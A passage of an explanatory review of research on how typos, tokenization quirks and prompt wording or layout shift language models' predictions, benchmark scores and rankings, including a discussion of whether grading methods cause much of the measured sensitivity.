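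The model also learns some of the pieces poorly. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how byte-pair encoding creates tokens such as "includ" as a step towards "include" and "including". Once the longer tokens exist, "includ" rarely appears on its own, but it stays in the vocabulary. A misspelling can make the tokenizer produce "includ" again, and the model has had little chance to learn its embedding.

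To find such leftovers, the researchers counted how often each token stays separate (F₁) and how often it ends up inside a longer token (F₂). They looked for tokens with a low ratio

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

and few different neighbours, as with "includ", which only a handful of endings can follow. The second condition spares useful pieces like the prefix "re". By this test, leftovers make up 5.1 percent of the English tokens in the Qwen tokenizer and 6.5 percent in DeepSeek-V3's. The figures are 8.0 percent for the tokenizer OpenAI has used since GPT-4o and 10.4 percent for Gemma 3's, though the researchers used different cutoffs for these two.

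The tokenizer can turn a typo into a large edit, but that does little to explain why the rule-based edits that Ribeiro and colleagues found change answers, because those edits change few tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "we'll" into "we" and "'ll". By the same rule, changing "What is" to "What's" only replaces the token for "is" with the very common token "'s". Doubling a question mark also adds or replaces just one token.

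### Character noise compared with deleted words

Tao and colleagues measured how much different kinds of noise disturb a text's tokens, and then how much the noise disturbs models. With character noise, each character has a probability ε of turning into a random one. Word dropout deletes each word with probability ε. They also imitated keyboard typos, which replace a character with one from a neighbouring key, and scanning errors such as "m" for "rn". They tested 13 noise levels from 0 to 0.5.

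The table shows the number of token edits per token of the original text at ε = 0.1.

| Tokenizer | Word dropout | Character noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM and BGE | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| Llama | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

At higher noise levels the ratio falls to about 4, so character noise disturbs the tokens 4 to 10 times as much as word dropout. Part of the gap arises because the same rate is applied to characters in one case and to words in the other. At ε = 0.1, word dropout removes one word in ten, but character noise damages 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent, of five-letter words. A single wrong character changes 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while a single deleted word changes 1.0 to 1.7, so the gap per edit is only two- or threefold.

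The researchers then tested nine embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector so that, for example, a search engine can find texts with similar meanings. They checked how well each model's similarity scores agreed with people's ratings of the same sentence pairs. They also tested 18 language models from nine families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, by comparing the probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens before and after they added the noise.

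To see whether models respond similarly, they calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across models as a percentage of the mean) and averaged it over the noise levels. If the models kept 50 percent of their performance on average, with a standard deviation of 7 points, the coefficient would be 14 percent.

| Percent | Word dropout | Character noise |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between embedding models | 2.2 | 14.2 |
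| Variation between language models | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Performance embedding models kept at ε = 0.1 | 87–89 | 51–63 |

Keyboard typos, scanning errors and swapped letters produced about as much variation between language models as random characters did, from 4.6 to 5.5 percent. A developer who switches language models can therefore expect a similar response to missing words, but should retest the response to typos.

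The researchers also fitted a curve to each embedding model's performance ρ at noise level ε:

ρ(ε) / ρ(0) = A·e^(−kε) + (1 − A)

A larger k means a faster decline. Across the nine models, k ranged from 1.41 to 1.57 for word dropout and from 5.68 to 8.70 for character noise. The curve is only approximate. A was close to 1, so k = 8.70 would leave 42 percent of the performance at ε = 0.1, but even the worst model kept 51 percent.

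### How much the tokenizer explains

According to Tao and colleagues, the models respond similarly to missing words because of how they were trained. They gave eight language models with different designs the same further training, which teaches a model to produce similar vectors for sentences with similar meanings. Variation in their responses to word dropout fell from 14.3 to 2.8 percent. Under character noise, it fell from 29.7 to only 13.0 percent, and the researchers attribute much of the remaining variation to the tokenizers.

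Embedding models that shared a tokenizer varied less under character noise (5.6 percent in one group and 8.6 percent in another) than all nine models did together (14.2 percent). But models that share a tokenizer often share a network design too. Better evidence comes from CANINE, a model that reads one character at a time, so a typo can't break a word into new pieces. With one character in ten replaced, CANINE kept 70 percent of its performance, while three models with the same training but ordinary tokenizers kept 49 to 55 percent. When one word in ten was missing, all four kept 85 to 90 percent.

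In another experiment, the researchers kept the share of wrong characters constant but grouped them into blocks. When the blocks were 12 characters long instead of one, token edits fell from 0.73 to 0.36 per token, and variation between models fell from 14.3 to 5.6 percent. Longer blocks also damage fewer words, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of broken tokens from that of damaged words.

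The number of changed tokens only partly explains how far an edit moves a sentence's embedding. The researchers found that word edits moved the embedding about three times as far as character edits that changed the same number of tokens. This makes sense because deleting a word removes its meaning, while a misspelled word usually keeps enough letters to be identified. Word dropout often changes a sentence's meaning, and a sentence that loses "not", for example, should get a different embedding.

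Heavy character noise does not preserve meaning. At ε = 0.3, only about 17 percent of five-letter words survive intact, and many readers would give up. The results at low noise levels are therefore the most relevant to brittleness. At ε = 0.1, the average shift in language models' predictions was 0.17 for word dropout and 0.30 for character noise, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. Character noise changed the tokens more than six times as much as word dropout did, but it shifted the predictions less than twice as much. Some of the shift from character noise may be appropriate, since a text full of typos is likely to continue with more of them.

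### How well models recover

Giving a model correctly spelled text split into unusual tokens shows how much harm the splitting does on its own. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, gave models the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with every character as a separate token.

| Accuracy (percent) | Normal tokens | Single characters |
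|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 69.6 |

The larger models evidently learned how words are spelled, although they had mostly seen those words as whole tokens. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, but its error rate rose by more than half, from 4.4 to 7.0 percent. The models' written reasoning didn't mention the strange input or rebuild the normal tokens, so the recovery must have happened inside the network.

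When the text was heavily corrupted, models often wrote out a cleaned-up version before solving the problem. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters did so in 67 percent of its answers, but Llama 3.1 70B did so in only 5 percent. Only a third of the Qwen model's cleaned-up versions were accurate. It solved 93 percent of the problems when its version was accurate, 28 percent when its version was faulty, and 33 percent when it didn't write one.

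Some problems may be easier both to clean up and to solve, so those figures alone don't prove that rewriting helps. But when the researchers told the model to remove the noise first, its accuracy rose from 43 to 66 percent, and a worked example raised it to 79 percent. The model wrote its clean versions in whole words instead of copying letter by letter, which the researchers take as a sign that it had recognised the words before it began to write.

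Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tracked this ability through the training of OLMo 2 7B. They split the same text in different ways, such as "probable" into "prob" and "able", and compared the vectors inside the network. As training went on, the vectors for different splits of a text grew more alike in nearly all layers but less alike in the last one. Text with typos followed the same pattern.

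The remaining differences can change the answer even when the wording is identical. On a set of programming tasks, trying several ways of splitting the same prompt into tokens solved some problems that the model missed when it read the usual tokens and varied its output instead. On easy problems, however, unusual splits could make results worse.

Steger and colleagues measured the effect on everyday multiple-choice questions. They gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters ten worked examples and then a question split into tokens at random. Accuracy fell by between 1.9 and 7.4 points on six common benchmarks, even though every letter was correct.

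### How much typos cost

To compare tokenizers fairly, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers. Each had about a billion parameters and learned from about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Native speakers then wrote altered versions of simple questions such as "The capital of France is". The researchers report the relative loss

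(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

so a fall from 80 to 68 percent counts as 0.15. That was the average loss for English questions with typos, spacing errors and similar noise. For the other languages it was 0.21.

These losses are probably larger than they would be for questions in general. The researchers kept only questions that most of the models answered correctly in their original wording, so the results include a few lucky answers that almost any rewording would have changed. This affects the comparison between tokenizers less, because all 14 models answered the same questions.

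Larger models did only slightly better. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the average loss over all kinds of edit was 0.26 for models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 0.22 for one with 7 billion. Size clearly helped only with noise, which fits the finding that larger Qwen3 models handle single characters better.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) report smaller figures in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*. They tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They edited French questions from seven tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and product reviews. The typos used neighbouring keys on a French keyboard and affected about 10 percent of the words. They left numbers and other essential words unchanged, and human annotators checked a sample of the edits.

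The typos lowered accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 points, depending on the model. Leaving out accents ("ecole" for "école") or apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai") lowered accuracy less. These are average losses from random edits, so they are smaller than the worst-case drops of 6 to 9 points that Romanou and colleagues found for word-level edits in Brittlebench.

Most of the correct answers that became wrong had only a small lead in probability over the runner-up. The researchers sorted each model's correct answers into quarters by the size of that lead. Answers became wrong most often in the quarter with the smallest leads and much less often in the others. A typo seems to shift the model's probabilities slightly, which changes the answer only when two options were almost equally likely.

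Even when an edit leaves a model's answer unchanged, it can change how far to trust that answer. Among Qwen3-14B's answers with a stated probability of 40 to 50 percent, 51 percent were correct on the original questions but only 34 percent on the heavily edited ones. Across all answers, the model's confidence matched its accuracy about as well as before, so an average would not have shown this drop.

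### Training on noise

The obvious remedy is to train models on text with typos. Tao and colleagues did this for an embedding model by pairing clean sentences with noisy copies. When one character in ten was replaced, the trained model kept 59 percent of its performance, compared with 52 percent before. For language models, further training on noisy text reduced the average shift in predictions from 0.30 to 0.17, the same as for word dropout.

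The effect on accuracy was less consistent. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models to sort news by topic and film reviews by sentiment, with and without noise in the training examples. The table shows accuracy without training noise, then with it.

| Accuracy (percent) | Clean text | 1 character in 10 wrong | 3 in 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, news | 67 → 68 | 67 → 69 | 46 → 59 |
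| 1.5B model, reviews | 90 → 87 | 79 → 77 | 57 → 62 |
| 7B model, news | 76 → 72 | 76 → 73 | 61 → 66 |
| 7B model, reviews | 91 → 91 | 83 → 88 | 55 → 74 |

The researchers emphasise the first and last rows and describe clean accuracy as essentially unchanged. In the two middle rows, however, training on noise lowered accuracy on clean text by up to 4 points, and it helped only at the heaviest noise level, with text that few people would write or be able to read. A company whose customers make an occasional typo could end up with a worse classifier if it trained on noise.

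### Training on random splits

A developer can vary how the tokenizer splits the text instead of adding typos to it. The toy vocabulary allows nine ways to tokenize "revolution": as one token, or with each of "re", "ol" and "ution" either whole or in single letters. A model normally receives only one of them. Training on random splits includes the others, so the pieces a typo leaves behind should be more familiar to the model.

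Steger and colleagues tested a Llama model of about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words, a task unusually sensitive to how words are split. After ordinary training, accuracy was 94.0 percent with the usual tokens and 29.8 points lower with random splits. When the training text contained one random split for every two tokens, the gap shrank to 0.5 points, and accuracy with the usual tokens was no lower than before.

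They also searched for the most damaging split of each question. This reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to 6.1 percent, compared with 64.2 percent on random splits. Their best training method, which chose evenly among all possible splits of a given length, kept accuracy at 69.6 percent on the splits found by this search.

An ordinary user can't choose how a service splits a prompt, so this kind of attack requires direct access to the model's input tokens. The experiments also used correctly spelled text. A typo introduces a wrong letter as well as changing the split, and the results don't show how well the training handles wrong letters.

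### Reading characters or bytes

Instead of word pieces, a model can also read single characters, as CANINE does, or bytes, the units in which computers store text. ByT5, a model from 2021, reads bytes, and its tokenizer has only 259 tokens. An English letter takes up one byte, so a wrong letter changes only one token in the input.

In the comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues, the model with this tokenizer lost 0.14 on noisy English questions, hardly better than the average of 0.15, and 0.18 on noisy questions in other languages, where the average was 0.21. It did better on English spelling and grammar errors, losing 0.04 compared with 0.11.

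This robustness requires many more tokens. A budget of 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer, so the byte-level model needed almost five times as many tokens for the same text. Its results are more impressive than they look because it learned from much less text in this comparison.

The most robust model used TokenMonster, a tokenizer with 32,000 tokens built only from English text. The model's average loss over all kinds of edit was 0.17, compared with an average of 0.24 across all 14 models. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, but TokenMonster treats the two as the same. The researchers suspect that this consistency made the model more robust, but they couldn't test its effect separately. The model was also less accurate on unedited questions.

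Models that read text one character at a time aren't necessarily robust to typos either. Belinkov and Bisk found in 2018 that character-level translation systems were very fragile. Such a model avoids broken tokens, but it still has to learn that "lnaguage" means "language", and clean training text contains few examples. The tokenizer determines how much a typo changes the model's input, and the training data affect whether the model can interpret it.

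### Repairing the text

Developers can also correct the input before passing it to the model. Yu and colleagues ran their edited French questions through the spelling checker LanguageTool. For the more heavily edited versions, accuracy rose by 0.21 to 0.92 points, recovering a fifth to three fifths of the loss, depending on the model. The program accepted only corrections of the kinds of error the researchers had introduced, so it may do worse on ordinary French, with its mixture of errors, names and slang.

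Sun and colleagues instead repair the tokenizer. Their program removes leftovers such as "includ" and rejoins the remaining pieces where it can. For example, "cor" and "ruptions" become "corruption" and "s". They report that this makes models more robust to misspelled input without retraining. The program can't correct a misspelled word, but it keeps some of the pieces the model handles least well out of its input.

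### Typos and stray spaces in messages to a doctor

A loss of a few points matters more when the answer is medical advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to changes in the way patients write. They used health questions from Reddit and cancer cases written by GPT-4, and left out cases in which the patient's sex was medically relevant. The models, all since superseded, were GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med.

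A program made typos by inserting or replacing letters at 3 percent of the positions in a text, or about 15 typos in a 500-character message. Another edit inserted one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5 percent of the positions. Many of these fell inside words and broke them into new tokens, much as typos do.

The researchers asked each model for advice three times per message. From the answers, they recorded whether the patient should manage the problem at home, visit a clinician, or receive a resource such as a test. Because the models' answers varied even when they repeated an unedited message, the researchers subtracted this variation from the changes they saw after edits.

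| Additional cases (percentage points) | Typos | Spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about managing at home changes | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Advice about visiting a clinician changes | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| New, mistaken advice to manage at home | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| New, mistaken advice not to visit a clinician | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The 1.1 points in the last row could be due to chance. Most changes caused by typos did not lead to less care. Gourabathina and colleagues found that overall accuracy on these messages stayed about the same, so some advice must have improved. Dramatic language ("wow", "good heavens") had a larger effect than either edit and changed the advice about managing at home in 12.9 percent more cases.

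The models also diagnosed 1,333 other cases, each in four formats, including a written case description and a simulated conversation. Typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points and extra spaces by 6.7 to 9.1. But all seven edits in this part of the study, including writing everything in lower case and swapping the patient's gender, lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Because such different edits had similar effects, something else about the edited runs may have lowered the scores.

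It is also uncertain how doctors would have responded to the same messages. *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice*, in Medical Economics, reports that changes in style or tone did not affect clinicians' judgement in follow-up work that was then under review. Fifteen typos in a short message are a different kind of change, so that finding may not apply to them. The original study had clinicians' answers for 80 percent of the cancer cases and 60 percent of the Reddit questions. It used a small Llama model to turn each model's advice into yes or no, and mistakes at that step could have added to the apparent changes or hidden some of them.

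## Prompt wording and format: how far benchmark scores move

Researchers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks ask each question in only one wording and layout, so the score doesn't show how well a model would do with another. People's prompts can differ from the benchmark's in their typos, in whether they put a colon after "Question", in whether they label the options with letters or numbers, and in how they ask for the answer.

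Published estimates of how much prompt wording and format change benchmark scores range from a fraction of a point to 88 points. The studies tested different models and edits and graded the answers differently, and some of the largest effects may come from the grading.

### Colons, capitals and spaces

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts. They varied the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage", the separator after each label, the spacing between fields and the numbering of lists. In one task, Llama 2 7B had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. It got 4.3 percent right when the prompt used the labels "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6 percent when the researchers removed the colons.

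Most differences were much smaller. The researchers tried ten random layouts for each of 53 tasks and measured the spread, the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 points. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 layouts, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The largest spread, 88 points, came from Llama 2 70B, a bigger model. Large spreads also remained in models trained to follow instructions and when prompts contained more worked examples.

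The spread between the highest and lowest accuracy grows as researchers try more layouts. Going from 10 layouts to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17 percent of the tasks. Changing a single part of a layout usually moved accuracy by less than 5 points. It moved accuracy by 5 points or more in 11 percent of cases when the grading program took the permitted answer the model gave the highest probability, and in 24 percent when the model's output had to begin with the exact answer.

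Sclar and colleagues found no reliable way to improve a prompt's layout step by step. They tested chains of three layouts, each differing from the one before in a single part. Accuracy rose twice or fell twice in about 33 percent of the chains, which is what you would expect if the three results were in random order. A layout that worked well for one model did not necessarily work well for another.

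### Fifteen edits on eight benchmarks

Romanou and colleagues tested newer models with Brittlebench, which applies 15 edits to eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. In the other two, models write computer code (HumanEval) or solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The edits form four groups:

- Word-level edits add typos, delete function words such as "the", split or merge words, or insert spaces.
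- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing changes the vocabulary or the grammar, or rewords the question freely.

The table gives each model's average accuracy on the six multiple-choice tests, followed by the points it lost to the most damaging edit in each group.

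| Model | Unedited (percent) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
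| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases lowered the score of every model except GPT-5 by about a point or less. Word-level edits lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, but the drops are that large only because the table shows the worst of six edits for each model. Claude lost the most from random runs of spaces, and GPT-5 from typos. Averaged over all six edits, Claude lost 3.2 points and GPT-5 5.5. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered Claude's score by only 0.2 points.

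The edits that caused the largest losses also damaged the text heavily, so those losses are weak evidence of what an occasional error does. By default, the program inserts between one and ten spaces after about one character in ten, so a 300-character question gets about 30 gaps. The typo setting targets about half the words, compared with a tenth in Yu and colleagues' French questions.

The edited questions still seem to have been answerable. The researchers used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions changed by the four edits most likely to spoil them, including typos and deleted function words. All but five (99.8 percent) kept all the crucial information. The researchers explain that splitting "greater than" can change the logic of a question, and that deleting "of" can make a quantity ambiguous. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's ratings in 94 percent of the cases they checked.

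Ten of the 15 edits lowered GPT-5's score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points, whether they put spaces around punctuation or rewrote the whole question. Since such different edits led to similar losses, the losses may have a common cause unrelated to the wording. These figures are averages, and the losses differed widely between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues recalculated the results with random selections of the six tests, the 95 percent interval for the loss from GPT-5's worst paraphrase ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

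### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues also report that harmless edits account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. This doesn't mean that edits change half of a model's score. The variance is that of individual answers, each counted as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Suppose a model answers four questions in four wordings each:

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share correct |
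|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the 16 answers are correct, a share of 0.625. The variance of a set of ones and zeros with mean p is p(1 − p), here 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. The researchers split it into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Y is the correctness of an answer, D the question and P the wording. The first part, 0.172, is the variance of the numbers in the last column. It arises because some questions are harder for the model than others. The second part is the average variance within a question. Only question C varies, with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the average over the four questions is 0.0625. The prompt's share of the total is 0.0625/0.234, or 27 percent.

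Suppose a better model also gets D right in every wording, while C stays the same. The shares of wordings answered correctly are now 1, 1, 0.5 and 1 for A, B, C and D, and the total variance falls to 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.109. The prompt part is still 0.0625, which is now 57 percent of the total. The better model is no more brittle, since C is still the only question whose result depends on the wording, and switching from wording 1 to wording 3 still lowers the score by 25 points. The prompt part's percentage doubled because A, B and D no longer differ in difficulty.

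The prompt's share was roughly half for most of the open models and lower, but still above 25 percent, for the two commercial models. The example shows why these percentages can't be used to rank models by brittleness.

They are also hard to interpret for a single benchmark. The prompt's share was more than half on MMLU and GPQA, and the researchers suggest that many models have reached similar levels of competence on these tests, leaving wording as the main difference. That would resemble the second example. But guessing also raises the prompt's share. A model that guessed afresh at every wording of every question would have a share close to 100 percent, because it would get no question consistently right or wrong. GPQA consists of very hard science questions, so guessing is at least as plausible an explanation there.

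The benchmark score can stay the same even when the prompt share is large. If wordings 3 and 4 turned a right answer to question C wrong and a wrong answer to question D right, every wording would give the same accuracy.

The method also mixes the effects of wording with chance, because Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once. If a model gets a question right half the time whatever the wording, its row can look just like C's. They therefore call the prompt's share an upper bound. How much chance matters depends on the model. Hassell and colleagues repeated the unedited inputs and found that Gemma 3 4B changed 0.3 to 0.4 percent of its grades on one dataset, compared with 13.8 to 16.0 percent after harmless edits. Chance therefore explains almost none of the changes after those edits. It explains more of the changes that DeepSeek-V4-Flash made when the researchers reordered the grading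 criteria.

### Reasoning before answering

A model that works through a question step by step might notice a typo and recover. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and three damaging word-level edits:

| Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy (percent) | Unedited | Edited | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 92.00 | 89.21 | 2.79 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 93.02 | 90.64 | 2.38 |

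Reasoning raised accuracy by about a point but reduced the drop caused by the edits by only 0.41 points. The edits also slightly lowered the quality of the reasoning, as rated by GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main tests, a setting that many developers use to save money. It would probably have scored higher with more reasoning, but the results for Claude give little reason to expect that the edits would have lowered its score much less.

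Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found larger losses with reasoning on than with it off. They put keyboard typos in 10 percent of the words in four benchmarks. GPT-5.4's accuracy on clean text was about 91 percent in both settings, but the typos lowered it by 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 points with reasoning set to high. Swapped letters lowered it by 5.0 and 8.7 points. The researchers tested this model on only 100 questions per benchmark, so the gap between the two settings is uncertain.

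Some of these typos may also have changed the question. On the mathematics problems, damaged numbers caused most of the failures in the models analysed, and a reader can't always tell what a mistyped number should be. Brittlebench doesn't add typos to equations or other mathematical expressions. Adding filler words such as "um" caused almost no drop in the scores of the open models Zhu and colleagues tested, which favours broken tokens over longer prompts as the explanation for the harm typos do.

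### The case against the graders

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from grading methods that mark correct answers as wrong. They tested seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each of six benchmarks, they kept the questions the same and used 12 prompt templates that differed in the wording of the instructions, the option labels and the way of asking for an answer.

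They then graded the results in two ways. For the multiple-choice tests, the older method was likelihood scoring, in which the model writes no answer and a program picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability. These probabilities may be misleading if the model would naturally begin with "The correct answer is" but the program looks only for a bare letter. For the open questions, the older method extracted an answer from the model's text and compared it with the official one by fixed rules. In the newer method, the model wrote freely and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether its answer meant the same as the official one.

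With likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's score on ARC, a test of school science, ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the prompt template. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points when a language model judged the answers. The lowest score was no better than random guessing among four options, although Gemma could answer about 90 percent of the questions.

Hua and colleagues also compared how the models ranked under every pair of templates, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

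| Average rank correlation | Models compared | Older grading | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The MATH result supports their argument, because the older grading program already recognised equivalent formulas well and left little for the judge to correct. The GPQA result is weaker support, because even with the judge, the ranking of the four open models still changed a good deal from one template to another.

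People then graded 600 answers per benchmark, covering 50 questions with all 12 templates. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were right with every template or wrong with every template. The researchers present this as evidence of stability, but the answers to the other 27 percent were right with some templates and wrong with others, and on GPQA this was true of 48 percent of the questions.

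This is compatible with stable scores. If each of the 12 templates independently produced an unusual result on 2.6 percent of questions, about 27 percent of questions would have at least one unusual result. Many of those changes would cancel out in the overall accuracy. Hua and colleagues make a strong case that average scores are steadier than earlier studies suggested, but a user who tries several templates on one question may still find one that changes the answer.

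### Which results the objection reaches

The objection clearly applies to Sclar and colleagues, who used likelihood scoring and exact matching. Llama 2's score of 4.3 percent on the stereotype task may not reflect what the model would have written in a free-form answer.

Brittlebench grades its multiple-choice tests on the model's written response instead of using likelihood scoring. The model can write freely but must put the letter of its answer inside a tag, and the program reads only what is in the tag. A correct answer outside the tag counts as wrong, and several of the larger score drops may include such cases.

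Padding with quotation marks cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5 to 21.9 percent. When the prompt included worked examples, accuracy fell from 33.1 to 10.7 percent. A model that was only guessing should get about 25 percent right on a test with four options, so 10.7 percent suggests that the scoring program often found no usable answer.

Brittlebench's mathematics results look doubtful even before any edit. Qwen3 32B solved only 65 percent of the unedited GSM8K problems in Brittlebench, but 96 percent in Zhuo and colleagues' experiments with single characters. Padding lowered the Brittlebench figure to 20 percent. The grading program may already have been missing correct answers, and it could have missed many more once the padding changed the form of the output. Different model settings may also have contributed.

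The gap between Claude's two results is similarly hard to interpret. In the main results, typos, deleted function words and runs of spaces lowered its score by an average of 5.1 points. In the reasoning experiment, three word-level edits lowered it by 2.8 points when Claude answered without reasoning. Unreadable answers could account for part of the gap, because the reasoning experiment excluded questions for which the program couldn't extract an answer. Large benchmarks such as MMLU probably also counted for more in that experiment, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

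Word-level edits cut Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 37.2 to 0.9 percent, because the model copied broken words such as "numbe r" into its code, which then failed to run. The grading was correct, but an edit that puts a space inside a variable name is hard to call harmless.

Hua and colleagues changed only the instructions and the answer format, so they did not test the effect of typos. The two studies largely agree on the effect of fluent rewording. Brittlebench's paraphrases lowered most models' scores by about a point or less, and Hua and colleagues' templates barely changed average accuracy once a judge graded the answers.

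### Large effects that remain with a judge

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, also used a language model as the judge, and it accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer. They still found large effects when they tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4 percent of GSM8K problems in their original wording, but it solved the original and every rewording for only 38.2 percent of them.

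The second figure is a worst case for each problem. If the 15 rewordings failed independently, each would need to break only about 6 percent of Phi-4's correct answers to produce that figure. Individual edits often broke more than that. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, adding whitespace broke 12 percent of correct answers, and splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions broke 49 percent.

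These rates are far higher than those in the other studies, and there are reasons to doubt them. Language models wrote the rewordings, checked them and graded the answers, and no person checked a sample. In the paper's main example, the original problem gives the thickness of some books and asks for the total. The paper prints only part of the reworded version, and that part asks several questions about the books without giving their thickness. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which would be correct if the rest of the text also left out the thickness.

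On average, at least one rewording turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one on 45.9 percent of the problems. This fell to 34.0 percent when a different model wrote the rewordings, checked them and graded the answers. Qwen3 8B solved only 48 percent of the unedited GSM8K problems, compared with 93 percent in Zhuo and colleagues' experiments, so something other than its mathematical ability probably lowered its score.

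Thakur and colleagues conclude that better models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weaker models can gain more than they lose. This is partly because a model that already solves 93 percent of the problems can gain at most 7 percentage points but lose up to 93.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* found much less damage on similar mathematics problems. It tested four older models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the stronger ones performed well despite paraphrases, typos and changes of layout. They did worse when the prompt contained conflicting instructions or an impossible premise. But the study records a collapse only when a model's accuracy falls below 80 percent of its original level, so a loss of 5 or 10 points would not count.

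### Changes in the ranking

An edit that lowers every model's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Romanou and colleagues found that a single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases, but they counted each benchmark separately and included any change in order.

The average scores over all six multiple-choice tests are steadier. Nine of the 15 edits leave the order of the six models unchanged, and each of the other six swaps two models with adjacent ranks. For instance, padding with quotation marks puts Qwen3 4B ahead of Qwen3 8B.

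On individual benchmarks, the average rank correlation with the original order of the models was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for padding with line breaks. For comparison, with six models, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94, and moving one model down three places gives 0.66.

The average loss in accuracy is a poor guide to how much the ranking of models changes. In Kostić and colleagues' study of 23 models, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by an average of 7.7 points but hardly affected the order. The study measured changes in order with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that reverse. For synonyms on MMLU, τ was 0.98, or two or three reversed pairs out of 253. Changes to sentence structure on SQuAD, the reading test, lowered scores by less than 3 points on average, but τ was 0.87, or about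 16 reversed pairs. GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th place to 9th.

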